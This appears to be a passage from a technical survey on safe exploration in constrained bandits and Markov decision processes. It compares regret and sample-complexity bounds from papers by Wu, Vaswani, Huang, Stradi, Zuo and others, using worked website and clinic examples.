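Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound for the company's exact problem, which holds even if the algorithm is given μ₀. Suppose one alternative is slightly better than the default and the rest are slightly worse. To find the better one, the company has to show each alternative many times, and if the differences are small enough, this testing would use up the entire permitted loss. Any algorithm that stays within the limit must therefore stop testing early and may miss the better page. In some environment, its regret is at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2.

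The result confirms how the fee scales, but its fee is much smaller than the upper bound's. For ten alternatives and α = 0.01, it guarantees a loss of at least 39, while the fee in the upper bound is 20,000, ignoring constants. The 39 matters from 1,000 to about 7,800 visitors, after which the √(KT) term is larger. For α = 0.1, the fee would be the larger term only below 78 visitors, but the theorem requires at least 129. So the theorem does not show that a 10% limit adds anything to this company's ordinary regret.

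The lower bound applies even if the company checks its revenue only once, at the end. An algorithm that has to pass only that final check can still do better in practice. Wu and colleagues tested Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS, which had low regret because it could explore early, but broke the limit in the first rounds. Garcelon and colleagues analyse a compromise in which a manager checks the total at regular intervals. The fee in their regret bound shrinks as the checks become rarer, and eventually disappears. This is consistent with the lower bound, because the intervals must then be so long that ordinary regret exceeds the fee anyway.

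### What the learner must know about the default

Conservative UCB can start without knowing μ₀ because the limit is relative to the default, so showing the default always satisfies it, whatever the default earns. The algorithm estimates μ₀ as it runs, which raises the factor of 6 in the gap-dependent penalty to 7. Knowing μ₀ also made little difference in simulations.

The fee is much larger when the alternatives don't have fixed averages. Wu and colleagues also consider a setting where an adversary chooses the alternatives' revenues visitor by visitor, while the default pays a fixed, known amount. The fee is then of order KL²/(αμ₀)², or 400,000 instead of 2,000 in the example with a 10% limit. Their proof allows for a complete loss on every visitor up to the last time the algorithm has to fall back on the default. They leave open whether the increase comes from the algorithm, the proof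 or the problem itself.

A real website would also use what it knows about each visitor. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe each action in each situation by d numerical features and assume that expected reward is a linear function of them. The default is now a policy that may choose different actions for different visitors. They give the algorithm the expected reward of each of the default's choices, and it tries something else only if the running total would stay high enough under the worst reward function that fits the data. The fee depends on d² instead of the number of actions, and it does not grow with T, even logarithmically.

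If the default's rewards are unknown, a second version of the algorithm needs only a lower bound r on them. The denominator of the fee changes from αr(αr + Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between the default and the best action, to (αr)². For αr = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, that roughly triples the fee, leaving aside other factors. Later work often still assumes that the default's rewards are known. For example, *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) gives the learner both the baseline action and its reward.

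The guarantee on the number of forced default rounds is loose. With four features, αr = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, it allows about 240,000 such rounds, even with the noise and logarithmic factors set to 1. Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 actions with four features, using the tenth-best action as the default. Their algorithm followed the default at first, then approached the unconstrained method's performance within 40,000 rounds, and it did so sooner when the limit was looser. It never broke the limit in the first 1,000 rounds, whereas the unconstrained method often did.

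All these guarantees concern expected reward. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, give a guarantee that holds with certainty for the reward the learner actually receives. Before trying an alternative, their algorithm checks that the total reward would still be high enough if the next reward were zero. The extra regret does not grow with T, and in simulations it stayed constant once the learner had finished exploring. Counting rewards already received is less pessimistic than using lower confidence bounds, so the algorithm returned to the default less often than earlier ones.

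In exchange, the default must give a known constant reward, as a bank deposit does, or at least a reward within a known range that excludes zero. A clinic could not meet this condition if it counted a cure as 1 and a failure as 0, because even its best-understood treatment sometimes fails.

### When the default does not restore the budget

In a bandit, going back to the default starts rebuilding the budget immediately, but it may not when actions change the state of the system. If an experimental dose has made a patient worse, the standard dose may do less good than it would have done from the start. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for a process that runs without being reset. It assumes that the learner knows the default policy's long-run average reward and how much its early rewards depend on the starting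 state, and that every policy eventually reaches every state.

Garcelon and colleagues write in their abstract that "being conservative does not hinder the learning ability" of their algorithms, and the regret does grow like √T. But their bound on the number of steps spent on the default also grows like √T, so it no longer limits the loss from safety to a one-time amount. The bound contains √T divided by the product of α and the default's average reward. With a 10% limit and an average reward of 0.565, that makes the term about 18 times larger. The term also grows with the longest average time that any policy takes to get from one state to another. They do not know whether a better method could avoid this dependence.

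Their simulation was more encouraging. A manager restocked an inventory with room for six items, using a default policy that earned about 94% of the best possible average. The conservative learner kept to the limit. It stayed close to the default at first, then behaved like the unconstrained learner, which improved sooner but broke the limit in many of the first 15,000 steps.

If the process restarts after each episode, as when the clinic takes a new patient, there is again a separate fee. Garcelon and colleagues' bound on the number of default episodes grows only logarithmically, but it contains the factor S²AH⁵ for S states, A actions and H steps. Yang and colleagues reduce the factor in the fee to SAH³. For the clinic with ten conditions, five doses and four visits, the factor falls from 512,000 to 3,200, before dividing by the margins.

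Starting afresh helps because each episode's expected surplus is added to a running total that the learner can use later. This resembles the cancellation in signed violation, except that the surplus must come first and the total can never fall below zero. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, showing the default 9,000 times builds up a surplus of 450. The company could then show 1,000 visitors in a row a page that earns nothing. Under the same rule, a clinic whose standard treatment cures half its patients could give it to 9,000 people and then give the next 1,000 a treatment that cures nobody. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the constraint to every episode separately, which rules this out because the learner cannot carry any surplus forward.

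## The Slater margin in the denominator

Conservative exploration adds a separate term to the bound, and this term matters less as the learner gathers data. Safety requires more data when the learner has to find a policy that respects the limit without drawing on an earlier surplus. The Slater margin ρ can then appear in the denominator of the leading term, so a narrow margin multiplies the data needed by the same factor at every level of accuracy.

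Vaswani and colleagues established this for a learner with a simulator that can take any state and action and draw a next state with the correct probabilities. The learner can test a dangerous dose thousands of times without harming a patient, so the extra data in their result is due entirely to the demands on the final policy, not to caution during learning.

Their decision process has no last step. A reward received t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. A policy that earns 1 at every step then has a total reward of 1/(1 − γ), which plays the part of the horizon H. With γ = 0.9 it is 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs this many draws from the simulator:

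relaxed feasibility: SA / [(1 − γ)³ε²]

strict feasibility: SA / [(1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²]

A learner with no constraint at all needs the first number too. The second is easier to compare with it if we write ρ as a fraction x of its largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). Strict feasibility then takes 1/x² times as many draws as relaxed feasibility. For ten conditions, five doses, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5:

| Margin ρ | Fraction x | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
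|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 200,000 | 20 million |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 200,000 | 2 billion |

Vaswani and colleagues report both results in their abstract, where they call the strict version "inherently more difficult".

### Why zero violation needs finer estimates

They explain the difference with a two-armed bandit. In the clinic's terms, suppose a strong treatment cures everyone but has an average cost ρ above the limit, while a mild one cures nobody and has an average cost ρ below it. The best permitted policy chooses between them with a fair coin toss, which cures half the patients.

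Now suppose the clinic knows everything except the exact cost of the mild treatment, and its estimate is too high by a small amount e. To stay within the limit according to that estimate, it has to give the mild treatment to a fraction ρ/(2ρ − e) of patients instead of half. This loses about e/(4ρ) cures per patient. If the clinic wants to lose no more than 0.01, its error must not exceed about 0.04ρ. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so the numbers needed are roughly these:

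| Margin ρ | Largest tolerable error | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 62,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 6.25 million |

The general argument has the same form. A learner that must not exceed the true limit has to aim for a stricter one, with a buffer at least as large as the error in its cost estimates. Each unit of buffer reduces the learner's reward by the dual variable, which is at most the largest possible reward divided by the margin, or 1/[(1 − γ)ρ]. To keep the loss below ε, the learner must therefore keep the buffer below about ε(1 − γ)ρ and estimate costs to within that amount.

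With N draws for each combination of state and action, the error in the estimated total cost of a policy is about 1/√(N(1 − γ)³). Setting this equal to ε(1 − γ)ρ gives N = 1/[(1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²], and multiplying N by the number of combinations, SA, gives the bound for strict feasibility.

Under relaxed feasibility, the learner instead loosens the threshold slightly. The best safe policy then still meets the loosened threshold under the estimates, despite their errors, so the learner loses no reward to a buffer. Estimating both reward and cost to within about ε is enough. Loosening the threshold also creates slack even where the original problem has almost none, so the bound does not depend on ρ.

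This saving depends on using the same ε for the loss of reward and the excess cost. Vaswani and colleagues note that the two tolerances can differ, and someone who cares more about the limit may want a smaller tolerance for excess cost. In the case above, with ε = 0.5 and x = 0.1, the same argument shows that a clinic that tolerates an excess of only 0.25 needs about four times as much data as the relaxed bound gives. At an excess of 0.05 it needs 100 times as much, but its estimates are then accurate enough for it to use the buffer and have no violation at all.

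The constants in the proofs widen the gap further. The conditions for strict feasibility require estimation errors of at most about εx/50, compared with ε/8 for relaxed feasibility. Even when the margin is as wide as possible, this multiplies the number of draws by a further factor of about 39, though a more careful proof could probably reduce that factor.

### How the algorithm works

One algorithm achieves both bounds:

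1. It draws N next states for every combination of state and action, and uses the observed frequencies as a model of the process.
2. It moves the threshold. For relaxed feasibility it loosens it by 3ε/8, and for strict feasibility it tightens it by an amount proportional to ε(1 − γ)ρ.
3. It applies the Lagrangian method to the model for many rounds. In each round it computes the best policy at the current price of the constraint, then adjusts the price.
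4. It outputs a lottery in which every policy it computed has an equal chance.

The policies can swing between safe and unsafe from round to round, like those of the older Lagrangian learners. Here the swings happen inside the computer, and the lottery averages them out before anyone uses the result. An individual patient may still draw an unsafe policy, because strict feasibility limits only the lottery's expected cost.

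The algorithm includes two further steps for the sake of the proof. It adds small random amounts to the rewards, so that each state has one clearly best action, and it rounds the Lagrange multiplier to a point on a fine grid. It could then have only finitely many problems to solve in step 3, and Vaswani and colleagues can show that the estimates are accurate for the solutions to all of them at once.

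Sample complexity does not include computing time. For strict feasibility, the number of planning rounds in the theorem grows like 1/ρ⁴, so a margin ten times narrower requires 100 times as many draws and 10,000 times as many rounds. The algorithm takes ρ as an input. A learner that does not know ρ can estimate it to within a factor of two with about SA/[(1 − γ)³ρ²] extra draws, which never exceeds the order of the strict bound.

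### Problems on which no method does better

The matching lower bound uses a family of problems in which a tiny difference in safety determines how much reward is available. Vaswani and colleagues require a safety score to reach a threshold, which is equivalent to limiting cost.

In each problem, the learner first chooses one of S + 1 sites. At a site it can take a rewarding route, where it earns 1 per step until it leaves at random, or a safe route, where it earns nothing. The rewarding route falls short of the required safety score by an amount of order ρ and the safe route exceeds it by ρ, so the best policy mixes them. At all but one of the sites, the rewarding route offers A actions, which differ only in how long the learner is likely to stay on the route. A longer stay raises both the reward and the safety score.

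In the reference problem, the remaining site is slightly better than all the others. In each alternative problem, one of the other SA actions is slightly better still. That action's direct effect on reward, about ε(1 − γ)ρ, is too small to matter, but its slightly higher safety score lets the learner spend less time on the unrewarded route, which raises the best achievable reward by about ε. A learner that must come within ε of the best reward therefore has to find that action if it exists, so it must check all SA candidates to an accuracy of about ε(1 − γ)ρ. This takes as many draws as the algorithm uses.

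The theorem is about the hardest problems with a given margin, when ε is small and γ is close to 1. Other problems with the same margin can be much easier if the dual variable is lower than the margin allows. At the clinic's limit of 10 days of side effects, ρ is 8, so the dual variable could be as high as 100/8 = 12.5 recoveries per hundred patients for each day. Its actual value is about 3.3. If the clinic knew that, it could use a buffer nearly four times as wide and would need about a fourteenth of the data.

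### The same split in later results

Researchers have since found the same difference between relaxed and strict feasibility in several other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies a process that runs forever, where a policy is measured by its average reward per step. Its bounds contain a time scale M in place of a horizon. M combines the time a policy takes to settle into the states it will keep revisiting with how much the starting state matters. Because average rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the Slater margin ρ is already a fraction of its maximum, and strict feasibility multiplies the bound by exactly 1/ρ².

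Their lower bounds show that the factor 1/ρ² is unavoidable. The lower bound that matches the full upper bound applies to methods that sample every combination of state and action equally often. For methods that choose their samples as they go, the lower bound still contains 1/ρ² but only part of the upper bound's dependence on the time scale. The upper bounds assume a condition on how much future rewards and costs can vary.

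Most real systems have more than one constraint. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues to d constraints. It defines the margin ρ as the largest slack that any policy has on its tightest constraint. Adding a constraint can therefore shrink ρ but never increase it. If the clinic also limited hospital visits, and no regimen stayed more than one visit below that limit, ρ would be at most 1, however much room there was on side effects.

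The bounds that Buckley and colleagues prove also grow with the number of constraints, d. They include a factor of d for relaxed feasibility and d³ for strict feasibility, or 5 and 125 with five constraints. Buckley and colleagues prove no lower bound, and they think d³ may be too high because the bound for an earlier method has a factor of only d. That earlier bound, however, depends more heavily on the horizon.

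They also point out that ρ is hard to estimate in practice. The learner can instead use the slack of any policy known to satisfy all the constraints, but this makes the bound larger. The clinic would replace ρ = 8 with the slack of its standard regimen, κ = 3, which would multiply the number of samples by (8/3)², or about 7.

| Setting | Violation up to ε | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted rewards (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/[(1 − γ)³ε²] | SA/[(1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²] |
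| Simulator, average reward (Wei and colleagues) | SAM/ε² | SAM/(ε²ρ²) |
| Simulator, d constraints (Buckley and colleagues) | dSA/[(1 − γ)³ε²] | d³SA/[(1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²] |
| Real episodes of H steps (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) |

The last row is the closest to a real clinic, because the learner has no simulator and must treat patients to learn anything. For the four-visit clinic and ε = 0.2, relaxed feasibility requires 80,000 patients, the same number as learning without a constraint. Strict feasibility requires 100 times as many if ρ is a tenth of its maximum. The lower bound for simulators also applies here, because anyone with a simulator could use it to generate the episodes that this learner needs.

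Liu and colleagues tighten the limit by Δ = ρε/(2H), which lowers the reward per episode by at most ε/2. They prove that the final policy has no violation by showing that this tightening eventually offsets the learner's errors. Over K episodes, the errors can add up to an excess cost of about √(SAH³K), while the tightening offsets KΔ. The two amounts match when K reaches SAH³/Δ², which is of order SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²).

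The final policy picks at random from all the policies the learner used, so its expected cost is the average of theirs. It meets the limit because episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, as with signed violation. A patient treated after learning may therefore get one of the early policies that exceeded the limit.

### Exploring safely before the goal is known

Huang and colleagues take on a harder task in the paper whose title promises safe exploration with "nearly no additional sample complexity". Their learner explores without receiving any reward. Someone specifies the reward only afterwards, and the learner must then produce a good policy without collecting more data. A clinic might want this if it planned to record one large set of treatment histories and decide later whether to prioritise recovery, pain relief or time in hospital. Huang and colleagues mention self-driving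 cars, for which a suitable reward is hard to write down.

Preparing for every possible reward takes more data, even without a safety constraint. The best earlier method needs about HS²A/ε² episodes when rewards are scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1. On that scale, the accuracy used for the four-visit clinic becomes ε = 0.05, and the clinic needs 800,000 patients instead of 80,000.

Safety constraints apply to both exploration and planning. In every exploration episode, the learner must use a policy whose expected cost is within a limit b. For planning, it receives a new reward and possibly a new limit on a different kind of cost. The policy it then produces must satisfy that limit exactly and come within ε of the best policy that does.

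Their algorithm, SWEET, starts from a baseline policy that it knows to be safe with slack κ. It keeps a model of the process and, for every policy, an upper bound on how far the model's predictions could be wrong. Call this bound the policy's uncertainty. In each episode, the version for small, fully listed state spaces does the following:

1. It adds the baseline's uncertainty to its predicted cost. If the sum is not yet below the limit by at least κ/2, the model is still too crude, and the algorithm uses the baseline again.
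2. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose predicted cost plus uncertainty is within the limit.
3. Among these it uses the most uncertain one, updates the model with the result, and stops exploring once even the most uncertain permitted policy is predictable enough.

To plan, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost plus uncertainty meets the new limit.

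SWEET can prepare this way even for later requests whose new limit may permit policies that the old one ruled out. It can learn about such a policy by mixing a little of it with a safe one. Suppose the safest policy has a slack of 0.1 and a risky policy exceeds the limit by 0.9. Choosing the risky policy one time in ten, and the safest policy otherwise, gives an expected cost exactly at the limit. If the algorithm can predict the outcome of this mixture well enough, it can also predict the outcome of the risky policy, though with about ten times the error.

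### What the SWEET bound contains

Let ρ be the Slater margin of the constraint during exploration, and let ρ_min be the smallest margin that any constraint, in exploration or planning, may have. When planning has its own constraint, the number of episodes is of order

HS²A/ρ² × [1/(ε²ρ_min²) + 1/κ²].

If planning has no constraint, ρ_min drops out.

The factor 1/ρ_min² comes from requiring strict feasibility, as Vaswani and colleagues identified. The planned policy may not exceed its limit, so the learner has to predict costs to within about ερ_min. The factor 1/ρ² comes from exploration, because with little slack the learner can mix in only a little of a risky policy. The term with κ covers the period before the algorithm has enough information to depart from the baseline, and it does not grow as ε shrinks.

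For the clinic, with ε = 0.05 and all constants and logarithms ignored:

| Margins (ρ = ρ_min = κ) | Safe exploration, planning without a limit | Safe exploration, planning with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no constraint) | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.5 | about 3.2 million | about 12.8 million |
| 0.1 | 100 million | about 8 billion |

The first row leaves out the fee, which is only 2,000 patients there. At margins of 0.1, the leading term is 100 times its unconstrained size if planning has no limit and 10,000 times if it has one. The fee adds 20 million patients in both cases, which is a fifth of the total in the first and negligible in the second.

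Huang and colleagues show that SWEET's rate matches the unconstrained one when all the margins are set to 1 and the cost to zero, which leaves no constraint to satisfy. The claim that a safety constraint "hardly increases" the sample complexity also requires treating ρ and ρ_min as constants and leaving them out.

Part of the increase may be due to the method. If the clinic can give the risky policy to one patient in ten, one might expect it to need ten times as many patients, not 100. A much cruder scheme achieves this by running the baseline with probability 1 − κ in each episode and an unrestricted exploration method with probability κ. No episode costs more than 1, so the expected cost is at most (1 − κ)(b − κ) + κ, which is less than b. The clinic then needs about 1/κ times as many patients as it would without the constraint. With all margins at 0.1, that is 8 million instead of 100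 million if planning has no limit, and 800 million instead of 8 billion if it has one. SWEET has the better leading term only when the baseline's slack is below ρ².

The crude scheme satisfies the constraint only because the limit applies to expected cost. One patient in ten still receives whatever treatment the exploration method chooses.

### When κ multiplies the leading term

Huang and colleagues have a second version of SWEET for problems with too many states to list. It assumes that d hidden features determine how the process moves from state to state, and that the true features are among a set of candidates the learner already has (an assumption called realizability). The number of episodes is then of order

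H³d⁴A²/κ² × [1/(ρ²ε²ρ_min²) + 1/κ²].

The baseline's slack now divides the leading term as well, so collecting more data no longer makes the slack's effect negligible. With all three margins at 0.1, the leading term is a million times its unconstrained size, or 10,000 times if planning has no constraint.

The extra factor is consistent with how this version explores. To learn the features, it has to take random actions at two consecutive steps. Because random actions can be dangerous, it randomises each step with a probability of only κ/6. For κ = 0.1, both steps are random in about one episode out of 3,600.

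According to the abstract, the two algorithms "match or even outperform" the best unconstrained methods. The improvement is in this second version, exploration without rewards. With all margins set to 1, its bound is H³d⁴A²/ε², whereas one earlier method for the same kind of problem needed H²²d⁷A⁹/ε¹⁰. This is a large advance, but it comes from a better algorithm and analysis, and the same algorithm needs even less data without a constraint.

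Huang and colleagues are open about this. All the margins appear in their theorems, and they call 1/ρ² a "blow-up factor" when discussing the first one. A constraint could have changed the powers of ε and of the problem's size, but it does not. In the first version, the baseline's slack affects only the fee. Their conclusion that safety does not "fundamentally" affect the sample complexity is also more careful than the title.

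Treating the margins as constants makes sense when comparing algorithms on a fixed problem, but whoever sets the limit can change them. If the clinic lowered its limit from 10 days of side effects to 8, ρ would fall from 8 to 6 and κ from 3 to 1. Assuming planning uses the same limit, the leading term would triple in the first version of SWEET and grow about 28-fold in the second.

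## A safe policy supplied in advance

SWEET keeps every exploration episode within its limit only because it is given a baseline policy with known slack κ. Nearly all theorems about hard constraints make the same assumption, and a small example shows why. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and the limit is 0.5. A clinic has three treatments. One costs 0 and the other two cost 1, but the clinic does not know which is which. For its first patient it can only choose at random, and any lottery over the three treatments gives at least one of them a probability of 1/3 or less. If that treatment is the one that costs 0, the expected cost is at least 2/3, so no lottery is guaranteed to stay within the limit for the first patient.

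The Slater margin ρ is 0.5 in all three cases, so a very safe policy always exists, but the clinic cannot identify it. Without further assumptions, no learner can combine sublinear regret with safety in every round, even in simple bandits, according to a proof by Bernasconi and colleagues cited in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024). *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) calls a known safe action "absolutely necessary" because the constraint applies from the first round.

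The baseline also needs some slack. If its expected cost were exactly 0.5, the clinic could not add even a small chance of an untested treatment, which might cost 1. The clinic would learn nothing about the other treatments from running the baseline, so it would stay on the baseline forever. Unlike a conservative learner, the clinic cannot use a surplus from earlier episodes.

### How the mixing rule works

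Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 0.4, so κ = 0.1. The learner wants to try a new policy that, as far as the data show, could cost as much as 0.9. It can run the baseline with probability λ and the new policy otherwise, provided that

0.4λ + 0.9(1 − λ) ≤ 0.5.

The smallest λ that satisfies this is (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.8, so the new policy runs in one episode out of five. In general, if the pessimistic estimate exceeds the limit by e, the new policy runs with probability κ/(κ + e).

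| Highest cost the data allow | New policy's share, κ = 0.1 | New policy's share, κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no data) | 17% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.51 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.5 or less | 100% | 100% |

With a slack of 0.01, the learner runs an untested policy in only one episode out of 51, so it collects data most slowly when it has the least data.

Stradi and colleagues use this rule in an algorithm called S-OPS, which makes two estimates of cost. It chooses a candidate policy using the lowest costs that the data allow, so it very probably never rules out the best safe policy. It then sets the probability of running the candidate using the highest costs they allow. Finally, it picks the candidate or the baseline at random with that probability and follows the chosen policy for the whole episode.

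Like any limit on expected cost, this one applies to the average over the lottery, so a patient who draws the new policy may still face an expected cost of 0.9. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if the limit applied to each treatment instead, no learner could solve a bandit with unrelated treatments, because it would have to give a treatment to find out whether the treatment was allowed. A learner can learn under the stricter limit if it can move gradually from the baseline towards any other action, as when a doctor raises a dose in small steps. If cost depends linearly on the dose, small increases that are certainly safe also show what a large one would cost.

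### Where κ enters the bounds

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) proves a regret bound of order √(KT)/κ with no violation for a bandit with K arms. Early on, the best safe policy may look unsafe, so the algorithm can play only a mixture of it and the baseline. To make this mixture look at least as good as the best policy really is, the algorithm multiplies its error margins for reward by 1 + 2/κ, which is 21 for κ = 0.1 and 201 for κ = 0.01. The wider margins make poor options look promising for longer, and the same factor multiplies the regret bound, which is where its 1/κ comes from. In simulations with four arms, lowering the limit towards the baseline's cost increased regret, while the algorithm kept its expected cost within the limit.

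Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, extend this approach to decisions in sequence. Their abstract promises regret of order √K over K episodes with zero violation. The theorem, for κ below 1, gives

H³√(S³AK)/κ + H⁵S³A/κ².

The abstract leaves out both the multiplier 1/κ and the fee, although the introduction mentions the multiplier and defends it as worth accepting to get zero violation.

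The fee comes from a start-up period in which the algorithm, like SWEET, runs only the baseline until its pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost is κ/2 below the limit. This period lasts at most on the order of H⁴S³A/κ² episodes. For the clinic with ten conditions, five doses and four visits, and κ at a tenth of the largest possible cost, that bound is 8 million patients, ignoring constants and logarithms. S-OPS has no such period because it mixes in a little of another policy from the first episode.

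The 2020 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues also contains a lower bound. For any algorithm, if T is large enough, some problem causes regret of at least the larger of √((K − 1)T)/27 and 1/(6κ²). The proof relies on an arm whose cost is either slightly above or slightly below the limit. The two possible costs differ by an amount of order κ, so distinguishing them takes about 1/κ² trials.

This left a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. With ten arms, κ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 1,700, while √(KT)/κ is about 316,000. In the lower bound, a narrow slack adds to the regret once, while in the upper bound it multiplies √T, so the two results did not settle which effect it has. They also did not show whether κ or ρ mattered. A later version of the lower bound cannot separate the two, because its baseline is the safest policy available, which makes them equal.

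### Looking for a safer baseline first

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) separates the two margins, κ and ρ. It studies adversarial losses, which can change in any way from one episode to the next, and measures regret against the single safe policy that would have done best over all episodes. S-OPS had an upper bound of order √T/κ² for κ below 1, and the best lower bound was of order √T/ρ. With κ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, these orders are 10,000√T and 10√T.

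Much of this difference came from the proof. Zuo and Stradi show that S-OPS, with no change to how it chooses policies, has regret of order √T/κ, which is 100√T in the example. The earlier proof counted the full error in a candidate's estimated cost, even in episodes where the candidate was unlikely to run. The new proof weights each error by the probability that the candidate runs.

To remove the remaining factor of 10, they use a new algorithm called MA-OPS, which looks for a safer baseline before it tries to reduce losses:

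1. It computes the largest margin that any policy could have, given the data so far. This is very probably at least ρ.
2. It takes the policy that achieves this margin under the optimistic estimates and works out how much slack that policy is certain to have.
3. If either this policy or the original baseline is certain to have at least half the optimistic margin, the search ends and that policy becomes the baseline.
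4. Otherwise, it mixes the policy with the original baseline by the rule above, waits until the new policy has run once, and starts again.

After the search, it runs S-OPS with a baseline whose slack is at least ρ/2. The learner does not need to know ρ in advance, and it stays within the limit throughout, with high probability. Ignoring the size of the problem and logarithms, the regret is of order

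√T/ρ + 1/(κρ).

The length of the search follows from the mixing rule. To recognise a margin of ρ, the learner must estimate costs to within about ρ, which takes about 1/ρ² runs of new policies, or 100 in the example. Before each of these runs, it runs the baseline about e/κ times on average, where e is the pessimistic excess over the limit. After n runs, e is at most about 1/√n. Summing e over 1/ρ² runs gives about 1/ρ, and dividing by κ gives a search of about 1/(κρ) episodes, or 1,000. If e stayed at its initial size, the search would take about 10,000 episodes.

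| Episodes (T) | No constraint: √T | S-OPS: √T/κ | MA-OPS: √T/ρ + 1/(κρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 101,000 |

The baseline's narrow slack now adds a one-time 1,000 to regret, while the narrowness of the problem itself still multiplies regret by 10 permanently. Making the dependence on κ additive instead of multiplicative is a real improvement, since κ can be small merely because the learner started with a poor baseline or poor records.

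However, the figure of 1,000 episodes leaves out the size of the problem. The full bound on the search contains L²X²A/(κρ), where L is the number of steps and X counts each condition at each visit as a separate state. The four-visit clinic has about 40 such states, so with these margins the bound is 128 million patients. This worst-case bound may greatly overstate how many patients a real clinic would need, and the paper reports no simulations to show by how much.

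### Why both terms are unavoidable

Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that satisfies the limit in every episode can improve on either term in the worst case, except by factors that are logarithmic or depend on the size of the problem. Their examples have only one state and three actions.

The √T/ρ term arises when an action with low losses has a cost either exactly at the limit or about 1/√T above it, and the learner cannot reliably tell which over T episodes. To be safe in the worse case, it must offset the possible excess by mixing in an action with slack of at most ρ, and so with higher losses, about 1/(ρ√T) of the time. For ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, that is 10,000 episodes, or 1%. If the first action was at the limit all along, the learner never needed the second. Running for longer does not help in the worst case, because a smaller excess is then just as hard to detect.

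The term 1/(κρ) comes from two low-loss actions. One has slack ρ and the other exceeds the limit by a similar amount, but the learner does not know which is which. With κ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the learner can give the two actions a combined probability of only about κ/ρ, or one episode in ten, without risking a violation. Telling them apart takes about 1/ρ² = 100 observations, so the learner needs about 1,000 episodes. It plays the baseline in most of these, and the baseline has much higher losses in this example.

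Both examples assume that mixing in the cautious action sacrifices a lot of reward. If the baseline performs almost as well as the best safe policy, running it too often loses little. In their later paper, Pacchiano and colleagues replace the factor 1/κ with (1 − r₀)/κ, where r₀ is the baseline's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Genalti and colleagues find a similar effect for adversarial losses. One part of their regret bound depends on how far the baseline falls short of the best safe strategy in each round, and they prove a lower bound showing that this dependence is unavoidable.

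A safer baseline therefore does not always give up fewer recoveries per day of slack. Compared with the best safe mixture, the clinic's standard regimen gives up 10 recoveries per hundred patients and has 3 days of slack, or 3.3 recoveries per day. The gentle regimen gives up 30 recoveries and has 8 days of slack, or 3.75 per day. Switching to the gentle regimen would let the clinic explore faster, but it would lose slightly more recoveries to offset a given excess. The factor 1/ρ in the bound covers the worst case, in which a baseline loses as much as possible in every episode.

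The multiplier also applies to some learners that are allowed to break the limit. Stradi and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √T/ρ on the regret of any algorithm whose total positive violation grows more slowly than √T. They also give an algorithm that needs no baseline and keeps both regret and violation to order √T, and neither bound depends on the margin. For ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, the choice is roughly between regret of 1,000 with total violation of up to 1,000, and regret of 10,000 with no violation.

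### Starting without a baseline

Stradi and colleagues also have an algorithm, CV-OPS, for cases where a safe policy exists but the learner is not given one. It first runs a search in which one component chooses policies that should reduce violation and another puts more weight on whichever constraint the learner is violating most. The search stops once the observed slack is too large to be due to chance. CV-OPS then runs S-OPS with a baseline that picks at random among all the policies tried. With high probability, the algorithm's cautious estimate of this baseline's slack is at least half of ρ.

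Nothing protects the patients during the search. The abstract describes the total violation as "constant", and it does not grow with T, but the bound is of order 1/ρ⁴. For ρ = 0.1 that is 10,000, not counting a further constant that is raised to the fourth power. Stradi and colleagues note that a better subroutine could shorten the search to order 1/ρ², which would be 100 in this example.

A comparison with MA-OPS shows the benefit of even a barely safe baseline. Both searches need at least about 100 informative runs to recognise a margin of 0.1. With a baseline whose slack is 0.01, the learner spreads these runs over about 1,000 episodes and never exceeds the limit in expectation. Without a baseline, it can do the runs one after another, but any of them may be unsafe.

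An earlier result, in the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, guarantees "bounded" violation for learners without a baseline. The learner is given how low a cost some policy can achieve, but not the policy itself. The algorithm bounds signed violation by tightening the limit at first and then gradually relaxing it. CV-OPS has a stronger guarantee because it bounds positive violation.

### The cost of certifying the baseline

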